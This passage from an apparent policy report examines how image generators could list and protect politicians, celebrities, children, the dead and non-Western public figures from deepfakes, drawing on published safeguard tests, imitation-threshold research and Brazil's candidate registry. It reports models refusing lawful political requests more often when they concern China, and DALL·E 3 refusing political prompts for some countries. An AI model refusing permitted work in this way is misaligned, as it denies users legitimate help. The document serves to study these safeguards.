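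Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, when its block rate jumped to about 64% and stayed there until two weeks after the election. During that period it blocked 96% of prompts for members of the two presidential tickets and 31.5% for the other politicians in the test. The company had announced no clear policy change, but the pattern looks like a temporary list of candidates. If so, the company switched it on after many Americans had already voted. The test measured only whether prompts got through, so it doesn't show whether any company could recognise a candidate's face in a finished picture.

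Earlier that year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* tested Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator with 40 prompts and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. The images could have supported false claims about candidates or about election fraud.

### Looser rules by the 2026 midterms

By October 2025, several companies had relaxed their rules. The Tow Center asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. Grok drew all of them, Meta AI drew all but Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT drew about half. Google's Gemini, previously one of the strictest in the centre's tests, had begun producing realistic pictures of Trump, Biden and Andrew Cuomo, the former governor running against Mamdani. Only OpenAI's Sora app remained highly restricted.

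The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, interviewed campaign professionals about the 2024 election. In a newsletter about its report on the interviews, CDT said companies' policies had helped prevent harmful uses of AI in that election, but these norms were "crumbling".

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested image generators before the 2026 midterms. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reported that every tool in the study produced convincing false content, such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box. When the researchers repeated their image prompts in October, Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved and now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing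 than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real safety improvements at only one of the six companies they retested.

No list of politicians would cover the examples Ahmed described, because they did not depend on a candidate's face. The person shown stuffing ballots, for instance, can be invented.

OpenAI's own results for 2026 are better but provide little information about candidates. In its tests for Images 2.5, the main model let through 0.35% of prompts designed to produce forbidden political images, compared with 1.06% for Images 2.0. Those percentages are consistent with one and three images, respectively, from about 283 prompts, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. It did not report how many prompts named a candidate or disclose any special rule for candidates.

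Campaigns meanwhile used AI openly. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reported that more than 200 AI-made advertisements had appeared by late October and that no federal rules covered the practice. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. In the best-known case, the Republican group Citizens for Sanity spent six figures on an advertising campaign with a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, singing a parody song in a dress.

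### Satire and late fakes

A list based on political office starts with the people voters have most reason to mock. It would block a realistic image mocking a president before one mocking a footballer, although the image of the president matters more to public debate. This is a serious objection to protecting office-holders from all depictions at all times.

The case for protection is stronger close to an election, when there may be no time to correct a fake before people vote. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how someone in Utah posted an AI-generated image of false election results before the polls had closed, and the lieutenant governor had to warn voters not to believe it. In New York, Cuomo briefly posted a deepfake advertisement that used racist stereotypes against Mamdani. Deleting it could not remove any copies that viewers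 had saved.

There is less evidence that such fakes change election results. PolitiFact concluded that 2024 was not the "AI election" many had expected, and Columbia Journalism Review reported that deepfakes had not played a large role. But if CDT is right that company rules helped, deepfakes' limited role in 2024 is a weak argument for dropping those rules. Dale Leal said the electoral effect of the 2026 advertisements was still unknown.

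Most viewers would probably recognise the Talarico deepfake as a joke, but it used his face to ridicule him. Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, according to PolitiFact, but Citizens for Sanity ran its advertisements months earlier. A face matcher with Talarico on its list could have blocked the pictures regardless of the election date, but it could also have blocked a harmless image of him singing at a fundraiser.

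A company could limit the loss by exempting cartoons, and by blocking realistic pictures of candidates only from the filing deadline until shortly after the vote. It could also filter pictures by what they show instead of who is in them. For the first Sora, OpenAI built a filter for deceptive election content, such as scenes of fraud or other illegal activity. In a test on about 500 synthetic prompts, the filter caught 98.23% of the deceptive ones, and 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were deceptive. Such a filter can protect candidates who aren't on any list, though it would probably miss an embarrassing picture that shows nothing illegal.

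### Incumbents and challengers

A list that covers only office-holders favours incumbents. In the Ohio example, at most 15 of the 78 candidates could be incumbents, so at least 63 would have no protection unless they held some other listed post. A user could then make a realistic arrest photograph of a challenger but not of the sitting member. A general model may have the same bias without any list, because it was probably trained on more pictures of the incumbent.

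Adding candidates helps only if the company adds rivals at the same time. Ballotpedia's battleground page leaves out major-party candidates until their primary is complete. A company that copied names from that page would protect a sitting member throughout the primary, but would protect challengers only after the primary and only if they won it.

Listing can also hurt a candidate. Cuomo's first advertisement of the general election showed an AI-generated Cuomo driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. The Texas Tribune (2026) found candidates in that year's Texas primaries using AI to mock their opponents. If a filter blocks listed faces even when the person agrees, candidates cannot make AI-generated pictures of themselves. This may hurt challengers more, because incumbents usually have more money for photographers and film crews.

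A company can treat rival candidates equally by protecting all or none of them. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT drew every New York mayoral candidate, so Cuomo, the former governor, had no more protection than Mamdani.

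## Listing celebrities and other famous people

A company can look up which posts politicians hold, but no government keeps a register of celebrities. A company that wants to protect famous people therefore has to rank them by fame and choose a cutoff, and the order depends on how it measures fame.

### Measuring fame

| Measure | What it counts | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | Readers who look someone up | Jumps when a person dies or makes news; English figures favour people known in the West |
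| News mentions | Articles that name someone | Mixes up people who share a name |
| Follower counts | A person's audience on one platform | Omits famous people without accounts |
| Request logs | Attempts by users to depict someone | Do not exist for a new product; miss requests that use a description or photograph instead of a name |

The order of a list ranked by page views can easily change with the period counted. *Wikipedia Turns 25* (Yasseri, 2026) gives 157.9 million views for the actor Dwayne Johnson and 156.8 million for the retired basketball player Michael Jordan. But in May 2020, when a documentary series about Jordan was on television, his article had 7.4 million views, more than any other article that month, according to Pew Research Center. A company that used that month's figures would have ranked Jordan above Johnson.

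Online video stars can change rank much more when a list counts photographs on the web instead of followers. Charli D'Amelio was once the most-followed person on TikTok, so she would rank near the top by followers, but she ranks much lower by photographs. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, searched a large collection of captioned web images and found 472 of D'Amelio and 706 of Cacee Cobb, who is married to the actor Donald Faison and is far less famous. Johnson's name appeared in more than 10,000 captions.

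Page views also depend heavily on single events. Mouriquand (2025) reported that the article on Charlie Kirk, an American activist, had nearly 45 million views in 2025, about 15 million of them on the day after a gunman killed him. Kirk's case was extreme, but Wolfram's *Most Viewed People on Wikipedia in 2025* (2026) shows a large news-driven peak for almost everyone on that year's list.

A company can reduce this effect by using median daily views instead of total views. Suppose a person's article gets 1,000 views a day on 364 days of the year and 15 million on the remaining day. The average is about 42,000 views a day, but the median is still 1,000. The median is better for a permanent list, though it would leave out people who need protection for only a few weeks.

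Counting news mentions can mix up people who share a name. A computer counting articles about the basketball player Michael Jordan will include some about a well-known machine-learning researcher with the same name. Wikipedia avoids this by giving each person a separate article.

For an image generator, request logs are probably the best of the four measures, because they record whom users want to depict. But the company's filters can distort them. If users learn that the generator refuses a singer's name, they may stop typing it, and the singer will seem less popular. Logs also contain the names of private people, such as users' classmates and former partners, so somebody has to separate those from the names of famous people.

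### Lists that companies have published

GIPHY (2019), a library of short looping animations, built a celebrity list from its own logs. Its staff took every celebrity name from the 50,000 most common searches, which gave them over 2,300 people, and published the list with free recognition software. (Clarifai, an AI start-up, had already shown a system covering 10,000 celebrities, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI That’s Into Celebrity Spotting* (2017).)

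GIPHY advertised 98% accuracy, but in its test on almost 1,000 popular celebrities, the software reached 98% precision at 75% coverage. This apparently means that it gave no confident answer for the other quarter. Such gaps matter more in a likeness classifier, where each missed face lets a picture through, than in a search engine, where an unlabelled animation is a small loss.

Finding photographs was harder for less famous names, because web searches returned more pictures of other people. GIPHY's engineers grouped the faces by similarity and kept the largest groups, assuming these showed the right person.

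Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) made a far longer list in *MS-Celeb-1M*. They started with Freebase, a database of facts about people and things, and selected real people whose appearance was known. They kept the million mentioned most often on the web, then published about 10 million images of the top 100,000.

Very few of the million people listed were celebrities in the ordinary sense. Over 90% appeared in fewer than 30 web documents, while the most famous appeared in more than a million. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) reports that a search for the word "journalist" among the 100,000 people with images found 798 people, with 69,219 images. The full list of a million names also included academics, activists and critics of face recognition, among them Shoshana Zuboff, the author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

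Guo and colleagues ranked people by web mentions, so they included writers and campaigners whose work gets them mentioned on the web. A company that built a protected list the same way would store the face templates of many people who had never asked for protection, including some who object to the technology.

Microsoft took the dataset's website down in 2019. According to Fortune (2019), it said that the site was for academic purposes and had been run by an employee who had since left. But researchers had already copied the dataset. *WebFace260M* (2022) reused the million names and added three million from IMDb, the film and television database. A company that publishes its protected list so that outsiders can check it should therefore publish only the names, because it can't delete other people's copies of the photographs and templates.

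### Listing whoever the model can draw

A company could list the people its model can draw when given only their names, whether or not they are famous. If the model has never learned a person's face, typing that person's name will produce a face that doesn't look like theirs, so there is no likeness to block.

The model's ability depends largely on how many pictures of the person were in its training data. Verma and colleagues called the number it needs the imitation threshold:

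threshold = the smallest k for which a model trained on k images of a person draws that person recognisably

To measure directly how many images a model needs to learn a person's likeness, researchers could train many copies of the model, each with a different number of images of that person. Verma and colleagues estimated that this could cost $10 million for one person with 100,000 available images. They instead compared different people in existing models.

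They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, from people with no images in the training data to people with many thousands. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training data is public, and did the following for each person:

1. They searched the training captions for the person's name and downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching images. On average, 74% of the links still worked.
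2. They computed a face template for each face and compared it with reference photographs that they had checked by hand. If the similarity was above 0.46, they counted the image as showing the person.
3. For names with fewer than 100,000 matching images, they used this count as it stood. For more common names, they scaled it up to the full number of captions. For example, if 200,000 captions named an actor and 60,000 of the 100,000 images they checked showed the actor, the estimate would be 200,000 × 60,000 / 100,000 = 120,000.
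4. They generated 200 images from each of five prompts, such as "X's face portrait", which gave 1,000 images per person.
5. They compared the generated faces with the ten training photographs that resembled them most, and averaged the similarity scores.

Finally, they sorted the people by number of training images and used a standard algorithm to find where the average score first jumped. People with few images scored close to 0, and the highest scores were about 0.5.

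| Model | Threshold for celebrities | Threshold for politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 364 images | 234 images |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 364 images | 234 images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 images | 369 images |

Politicians probably needed fewer images than celebrities because more of their photographs showed them alone. Among people with under 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities. The researchers' range of 200 to 600 images also covers art styles, although their lowest estimate for a style was 112.

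Fifteen participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of them above the threshold and half below it. In 82.5% of cases, the threshold correctly predicted whether participants would see a likeness.

### Assumptions and exceptions

The method assumes that people within a group are interchangeable, so the result for one actor with 400 images would also hold for another actor with 400. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the number of images and the quality of the likeness, and that the model learns equally well from every image.

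Verma and colleagues tested the first assumption by comparing people whose image counts differed by less than ten. The average difference in their scores was almost zero. This is weaker support than it seems, because positive and negative differences can cancel out in an average, so the scores within individual pairs could still have differed a lot.

The paper's own exceptions contradict the third assumption. The model drew Cacee Cobb poorly even though she had 706 images, well above the threshold, probably because only six of them showed her alone. Another exception, the Swedish princess Sofia Hellqvist, was alone in just 67 of her 1,296 images.

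Other people seemed to fall below the threshold because the researchers had searched for only one version of their names. They counted 172 images of the actor Thandiwe Newton, yet the model drew her much better than it drew celebrities with similar counts. Adding the spelling "Thandie" raised the total to 12,349.

The count also leaves out pictures whose captions do not name the person. In a random sample of 100,000 images, the software found Abraham Lincoln's face in 52, and only one caption named him. The researchers considered such omissions a small share of the whole sample, but they made up 98% of Lincoln's pictures. The omissions may not matter much, since a model probably learns little about a name from a picture whose caption omits it.

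A developer could still use the method on its own training data. It should search for every spelling and stage name, and set the cut-off below the estimated threshold, because leaving out someone the model can draw is worse than including someone it can't. But the figures of 234 to 527 apply only to these old Stable Diffusion models, so a developer would have to measure the threshold again for a new model.

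### Tests on newer models

Later research suggests that newer models do not always reproduce more people's faces. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,269 public figures, from superstars to people with about ten Wikipedia views, on two Stable Diffusion XL models and two newer Flux models. The Flux models reproduced named people less faithfully. For the actor Casey Wilson, the Stable Diffusion XL models scored above 0.37 for similarity to a real photograph, while the Flux models scored below 0.07. Some users suspect that Flux's developers removed names from the training captions, but nobody has confirmed this.

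The models generally produced better likenesses of people with more page views, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model. Squaring these figures shows that page views explained only 13% to 28% of the variation in likeness quality. A list based on page views would therefore include many people the model cannot draw and miss some it can.

Alper and colleagues also found a way to test a name without any reference photograph. They ask the model for several pictures of the same person and measure how much the faces differ. If **e**₁ to **e**ₖ are the templates of k generated faces and **ē** is their average, the spread is

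δ = (1/k) Σ ‖**e**ᵢ − **ē**‖²

If the model has learned what a person looks like, it generates roughly the same face each time and δ is small. Otherwise, it generates different faces and δ is larger. To test this, the researchers made up names similar to real ones, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Using δ together with a comparison against faces generated for other names, they could tell real names from invented ones with 79% accuracy on the base version of Stable Diffusion XL, and 90% for the more famous half. The method is accurate enough to suggest candidates for a list, but the researchers warn against relying on it alone for any individual.

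*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 14 generators, run in March 2026, that covered fictional characters and company logos as well as celebrities. The generators produced recognisable celebrities less often than anything else in the test. Of 56 attempts to depict the actor Daniel Craig, the generators refused 7, produced a recognisable Craig in 19, and produced a picture not recognisable as him in the other 30. The researchers suggested several possible reasons, including vague descriptions in some prompts and developers removing celebrities from training data.

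Across all categories, well-known subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as lesser-known ones, but the generators refused prompts for them only 1.2 times as often. This could mean that companies' name blocklists extend well beyond the biggest stars. But the prompts for celebrities contained the words "real-life celebrity", so some filters may have reacted to those words rather than the name.

Hoag and colleagues also had trouble measuring fame. They got their less mainstream names from a language model, so even their obscure subjects were famous enough for the model to name. Their recognition software probably identified famous subjects more reliably than obscure ones, so the true gap in appearances may be smaller than 1.7.

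### Why uploads and web search weaken this test

All these tests measure what a model can draw from a text prompt. If a user uploads a photograph, the generator needs only that one picture instead of several hundred in its training data, so a list of everyone it can draw would have to include practically everybody.

Live web search could have a similar effect. OpenAI said that the thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 can use live search data when it makes a picture, but did not say whether the generator can copy a face from a photograph it finds. If it can, a user might need only a name to get a picture of someone who became known after the model's training ended.

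The test is still useful for accidental likenesses. When a user asks for "a famous pop star" and gets a real pop star's face, that face must have come from the model's training. A company should therefore list the people its model draws well, even if their page views are modest, and then add people from its request logs.

### People who have died

Dead people cannot opt out, and some of them are very popular subjects. Biometric Update reported that after Sora 2 launched, users made realistic videos of Martin Luther King stealing from a grocery store. OpenAI blocked King's likeness, but said there were "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures if their estates agreed. King's daughter Bernice wrote, "Please stop," and Robin Williams's daughter had publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father.

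A company should not remove people from its list when they die, because interest in them often peaks then. In 2025, 13 people had the week's most-viewed Wikipedia article after they died, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper. Keeping people listed for a fixed period after death, perhaps ten years, would protect grieving families without requiring them to contact every AI company.

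After that, historical figures should be off the list unless their estates object. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so his family would have to ask for him to be listed. Even then, a complete block would give the family control over how others portray a major historical figure. A history teacher may want a realistic picture of King speaking in Washington, and a company could allow it while blocking pictures of him shoplifting. To do this, the company would need a general model to judge the scene.

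### Famous children

Fame is a poor test for deciding which children to protect, because a fake can harm a child whom few people know. Charli D'Amelio was still a minor when she became the most-followed person on TikTok, and a list based on web photographs might have missed her. A company should protect any child it can identify, whether the child is an actor, an athlete or a politician's daughter.

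Children are harder to list than adults. Their faces change quickly, so the company needs new reference photographs more often, and it needs a parent's permission to store a child's face template. To protect children who aren't listed, the company can block realistic pictures whenever the prompt names a child or the user uploads a child's photograph.

When a listed child turns 18, the company should apply its rule for adults, but keep the childhood photographs if the person agrees. Without them, a user could request an image of an adult film star as a ten-year-old, and the classifier might not match it to the adult reference photograph.

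### Relatives of famous people

Celebrities' relatives can become targets too, but adding five relatives for each of 10,000 celebrities would expand the list to 60,000 people. Many of the relatives would be private individuals who might not want a company to store their faces. It makes more sense to add only relatives who ask to be included or who appear often in the request logs.

Their photographs also need checking by hand. Verma and colleagues collected reference photographs with software that, like GIPHY's, looked for the largest set of similar faces. For Miguel Bezos, it selected pictures of his more famous son, Jeff. They also found that pictures captioned with the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, often didn't show her. If a company made the same mistake with Miguel Bezos, its classifier would block pictures of Jeff under both names and let pictures of Miguel through.

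### People briefly in the news

A crime victim or the subject of a viral video may be famous for a week. An annual ranking would include such a person months too late, and one based on median daily page views might never include them. A company could instead keep a temporary list, adding anyone whose page views rise to, say, 50 times their usual level and removing them 90 days after the views return to normal. Many of these people have no Wikipedia article, so staff would also have to monitor the news and requests to the generator.

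The model probably cannot draw these people from training, so the main risks are uploaded photographs and possibly web search. One good reference photograph would let a face matcher catch both. But the first photographs to circulate after a crime sometimes show the wrong person, so an employee should confirm who is pictured before adding the face.

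## Covering public figures outside the West

Suppose almost everyone in Egypt would recognise a television presenter called Mohamed Abdel Rahman, but nobody drawing up an American company's protected list has heard of him. To protect him, the company has to find his name, connect its different spellings and get a photograph that really shows him. Its software then has to match his face without blocking pictures of other Egyptian men.

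### Finding the name

A company building a likeness classifier can find members of Egypt's parliament on the membership roll. Presenters, singers and athletes hold no office, so the company has to measure their fame, and the most convenient measures favour people who are written about in English.

A presenter in Egypt might have an Arabic Wikipedia article that gets 2 million views a year and an English one that gets 15,000. In a ranking by English views, he would come below many minor American actors. Adding up the views in every language would help him, but a presenter in Iceland would still rank below him because far fewer people live there. A fairer method is to rank people within each country, using the language editions that people there read, and to select the same number from each country.

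Request logs have a similar weakness. A country with few users contributes few names, even if a single fake could reach millions of people there.

Asking a language model for names is quicker, but the model may leave out the same people as the staff. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3's safeguards in 2023, it used GPT-4 to write 500 prompts asking for public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures and none of the launch version's. OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from its user trial that were likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% of them did. It did not break down either result by country, although it acknowledged elsewhere in the system card that DALL·E 3 tended towards a Western point of view.

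These results are good for the people named in GPT-4's 500 prompts. But suppose only five of those prompts named African politicians. A system that failed on 45% of African politicians would still have about a 5% chance of passing all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on them would prove little.

The scoring had the same weakness. A perfect likeness of Abdel Rahman would have counted as a success if neither GPT-4 nor the human reviewers recognised him.

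### Matching the spellings

Arabic names have no single English spelling. "Mohamed" can also be written Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohammad, and "Abdel Rahman" can be written Abdul Rahman, Abdelrahman, Abdurrahman or Abd al-Rahman. The full name "Mohamed Abdel Rahman" therefore has at least 20 English spellings, in addition to the Arabic one. A blocklist that contains only one of the 20 will miss the other 19 unless the software also matches similar spellings.

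The company also has to decide which version of a prompt to check, because many generators rewrite prompts before drawing. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied this step in three systems in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever its original language. The researchers paired OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 with a small OpenAI language model for the rewriting, and 52.6% of its rewritten prompts were in languages other than English.

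An English blocklist applied after prompt rewriting might therefore catch an Arabic request on one system and miss it on another. The researchers' prompts described everyday scenes without personal names, so their study does not show how any of the systems would spell Abdel Rahman. A company should check both the original and rewritten prompts, and store each name in its original script as well as in English.

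Spelling also affects whether a developer thinks its model can draw someone, as Verma and colleagues found with Thandiwe Newton. A developer who searched only for "Mohamed Abdel Rahman" might miss most pictures of the presenter, especially those with Arabic captions, and wrongly conclude that the model had never learned his face.

Adding all 20 spellings would block more innocent requests, because many ordinary men share the name. For common names, it is better to let the prompt through and rely on the output check.

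### Finding the right photographs

A common name also makes the right photographs harder to find. An English image search for Abdel Rahman may return a footballer, a professor and several private individuals. GIPHY's method, which keeps the largest group of similar faces, would pick whichever namesake has the most pictures online. If the footballer is better known abroad, the company will store his face under the presenter's name, the same kind of mix-up as with Miguel and Jeff Bezos.

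Searching in Arabic and adding the name of his programme would probably fix this. The company could also ask his broadcaster for a portrait. Either way, someone who knows Egyptian television should confirm that the photograph shows the right man.

Finding people who know each country's celebrities takes money and time. Urman and colleagues had native speakers check their translations, and their budget and the supply of speakers limited which countries they could include. They covered only Cameroon in sub-Saharan Africa and only Mexico in Latin America. A company making a worldwide list has far more money than a university team, but it needs people with this knowledge for nearly 200 countries.

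### Matching the face

Once the company has a good photograph, the software should recognize Abdel Rahman's face about as reliably as other people's. A 2019 NIST study found that the rate at which software failed to match two pictures of the same person often varied between demographic groups by a factor of less than three.

False match rates varied far more, often by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100, when NIST compared good-quality application photographs of people born in different countries. For most algorithms, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs cause much of the difference. These figures are seven years old and come from photographs of real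 people, so a company should measure the rates again with its own software and generated pictures.

For an image generator, a false match means blocking a harmless picture. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 pictures of ordinary Polish people, and the rate for Kenyans is ten times higher. If users make 100,000 pictures of each group, it will wrongly block 100 pictures of Poles and 1,000 of Kenyans. If the rate for Kenyans were 100 times the Polish rate, it would block 10,000 pictures of Kenyans, or one in ten. A Kenyan user making pictures for a family album or a shop's advertisement would find the product much less reliable and would probably never learn why.

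Improving coverage can make this worse. Face matchers confuse people more often when they share a region, sex and age group. If the list contains no Kenyan men, few of its entries will resemble an ordinary Kenyan man. If the company adds 300 Kenyan politicians and musicians, it protects those 300 people but creates 300 new chances to block a picture of somebody else. (False matches grow with any list, but here they fall mainly on the listed people's compatriots.)

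Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce these errors but would let more fakes through. The company could instead set a separate threshold for each listed person:

1. It collects a large set of faces of strangers from the same country as the listed person. It could use generated faces, to avoid storing those of real people.
2. It compares each of them with the listed person's template.
3. It sets that person's threshold so that, for example, 1 in 100,000 strangers scores above it.

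Setting a separate match threshold for each protected person would make false matches about equally rare for everyone on the list. But if the software is poor at distinguishing Kenyan faces, the thresholds for Kenyan politicians will be high. Fewer ordinary Kenyans will be mistaken for those politicians, while more imperfect likenesses of the politicians will pass. Only software that distinguishes the faces better can reduce both errors, so a company that wants to protect people worldwide should compare several matchers on faces from many regions before choosing one.

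### What a test across countries found

Greene and colleagues measured how often generators refused requests for named politicians, all of them American. Urman and colleagues covered many more countries but asked for types of people and scenes, such as "a lawyer in Finland", instead of named individuals.

For one study, researchers wrote 280 prompts on 14 subjects, including politics, religion, housing and policing. They submitted each prompt once in English with no country named, and once for each of 31 pairings of a language and a place, such as Arabic and Egypt. This gave 8,960 prompts for each system. If a system refused a prompt, they tried again, up to five times for each picture they wanted.

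Imagen 4 eventually produced a picture for every prompt. DALL·E 3, tested in January 2025, produced none for 152 of the 8,960 prompts. Nearly all of its refusals concerned politics, and they varied greatly by place.

| Language and place | DALL·E 3's refusal rate for politics |
|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese, China | 72% |
| Traditional Chinese, Taiwan | 66% |
| Ukrainian, Ukraine | 52% |
| Russian, Russia | 50% |
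| English, in the US, UK, India and Australia | Under 17% |

The pattern had mostly disappeared by April 2026, when GPT-Image-1.5 was tested. The model refused requests about policing, immigration and politics somewhat more often than requests about other subjects, but it refused no more than 20% of the time for any subject, and refusal rates did not differ much between places.

The DALL·E 3 results do not show whether language or place caused the refusals, because the researchers changed both together. A filter might have reacted to the Chinese text, to the word "China" or to the combination. Each pairing also had only 20 political prompts, so a few sensitive ones could have had a large effect on the results.

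These refusals do not show that DALL·E 3 protected Chinese or Russian politicians well. A filter can refuse to generate a picture of an unnamed Chinese politician because the subject seems sensitive, and still fail to recognise a particular Chinese minister. When that happens, users in China cannot illustrate an article about an election, but someone who avoids political words can still fake a picture of the minister.

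Prompt rewriting may provide some accidental protection. When the researchers asked DALL·E 3 for an image of an opposition politician in Australia, it changed the request to "a generic politician" with neutral features, and added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. This kind of rewriting makes a real politician's face less likely to appear by chance.

To measure protection directly, researchers would need to request images of named people with comparable jobs in each country, such as the finance minister, the opposition leader and the best-known news presenter. They should use the same harmless scene each time, in English and in the local language, and record refusals separately from pictures that do not look like the person. Otherwise, a model that cannot draw Nepal's finance minister would appear to protect him. People from each country would have to judge whether the pictures look like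 the person requested.

### Whether the maker's home country matters

Most countries have no leading image-generation company, so their public figures depend on lists made in the United States or China for protection. Research on text models suggests that a company's home country can affect what its models refuse.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models. The main experiment used 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each written in three versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed. For example, Beijing and Shanghai became Washington and Atlanta, or the fictional Kingsport and Fairhaven.

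Models from Chinese developers refused substantially more often when a request concerned China than when the same request concerned a foreign or invented place. They treated the foreign and invented places about equally, so naming a place does not by itself explain the difference. A model's general level of caution cannot explain it either, because each model received all three versions of the request.

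The evidence for a broader national difference was much weaker. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests, but with only eight models, a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points.

Liu and colleagues did not test images or named people, and they could not determine whether regulation, training data or company policy caused the Chinese models' behaviour. Still, a Chinese image company will probably pay more attention to pictures of Chinese leaders than of Brazilian ones.

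The study also suggests a danger in protecting foreign leaders. The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests to organise people, even in support of the government, but they also refused some requests that only criticised it. If an image company blocks every picture of an authoritarian president, it may likewise help that president suppress satire.

In a country that bans opposition parties, the government's official list of legislators and candidates leaves out the opposition leaders most likely to be targets of state propaganda. A company that protected only the people on that list would stop dissidents from mocking ministers but let the ministers' supporters make fake arrest photographs of dissidents. For such countries, the company should add opposition figures from independent sources, including those in prison or exile, or protect neither side.

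### An example from Brazil

The work is much easier when an election authority collects the names and photographs, as in Brazil. The country held a general election on October 4, 2026, with run-offs on October 25. Zigoni, Camargo and colleagues (2026) counted the candidates in *Levantamento preliminar*, using data from the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) on August 16, the day after registration closed.

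| Office | Candidates |
|---|---|
| State deputy | 11,074 |
| Federal deputy | 7,594 |
| Senator | 314 |
| All other posts, including president, governor and running mates | 1,466 |
| Total | 20,448 |

The number of candidates was 26.9% lower than in 2022, when there were 27,957. Protecting every candidate in this election would still take almost half as many entries as protecting every national legislator in the world.

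Each candidate must submit a recent photograph. According to the registration handbook of TRE-AL, the electoral court of the state of Alagoas, it must be a colour portrait from the front, with a plain background and nothing that makes the candidate hard to recognise. These conditions are nearly ideal for a reference photograph. However, the picture is only 161 by 225 pixels, so the face may be less than 100 pixels wide. That is probably enough for a modern face matcher, but the company should test this and look for a larger picture where it can.

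Under TSE's *Resolução nº 23.754* (2026), anyone may consult candidates' registration files and documents online, including the photographs, but not private details such as addresses, telephone numbers and identity documents. To guard against wrong pictures, the court suspends publication of a photograph that appears to come from the internet and can require the party to show that the candidate authorised it.

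A company might be able to download the pictures in bulk, because the court's open-data portal has offered candidates' photographs for an entire state in a single archive. For example, TSE's *AC* (2023) contains pictures from the 2010 election in Acre, under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit. The company would need to check the format and licence for 2026.

Names are messier than the photographs, because candidates choose the name voters see. *Nomes na urna e identidade profissional, setorial, política e simbólica* (2026), a study by DIAP, a research body funded by Brazilian trade unions, covers 7,709 candidates for federal deputy. (This is 115 more than Zigoni and colleagues counted, perhaps because the register had changed or the two teams removed duplicates differently.) Of these candidates, 1,690 used a name that advertised a profession, religion, cause or something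 similar. This group includes 391 people who called themselves "Doctor", and others with names like "Ferreirinha do Hospital", roughly "little Ferreira from the hospital".

A blocklist of legal names would miss a request that uses a ballot name, such as Ferreirinha do Hospital. Ballot names could also become outdated after the election, because some winners change the name they use. One deputy who was running again as "Gilvan, o Federal da Direita" had used the name "Gilvan da Federal" in Congress. Candidates can also have the same or similar names. The company should store the legal name, the ballot name and any parliamentary name under one identifier.

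Brazil's taxpayer number, the CPF, could serve as that identifier. In January, Mendes (2026) reported in *Following civil society action, the TSE will once again disclose candidates’ CPFs* that the electoral court (TSE) had removed the number from the list of confidential data in its draft rules after nine organisations asked for its publication. The final resolution also does not list the CPF among the details to be withheld.

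With these records, a company could have worked to the following calendar:

1. **August 16:** It downloads the register and removes duplicate entries. Zigoni and colleagues found 53.
2. **August 30:** After two weeks of computing templates and checking doubtful photographs, it lists all the candidates on the same day, five weeks before the vote.
3. **September 4 and 14:** It updates the list after the deadlines for filling vacant places and for replacing candidates. After September 14, a party can replace only a candidate who has died.
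4. **November 3:** Thirty days after the first round, it removes the losers, except those who hold another listed office.
5. **November 24:** It does the same for candidates who lost in the run-offs.

A candidate who replaces another after the court has prepared the data for the voting machines runs with the original candidate's name, number and photograph. A company that copied the ballot photograph would protect the person who had left the race, so it should use the photograph in the replacement's own registration file.

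The company would also have to check how well its software distinguishes Brazilian faces. Of the 20,448 candidates, 49.8% described themselves as black or brown, and 191 as Indigenous. Error rates could differ widely between these groups, and a single rate for "South Americans" would not show this. The court also allows ethnic and religious clothing and body paint in the official photographs. A matcher might miss a fake that shows the same person without the paint, so the company should add a second photograph for those candidates.

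Candidates acknowledge that the court will publish their registration data, but they do not consent to a foreign company turning their public portraits into face templates. According to TRE-AL, people may use the data only for legitimate purposes compatible with the public interest. Protecting candidates from fakes may qualify, but a company would need legal advice before storing more than 20,000 faces.

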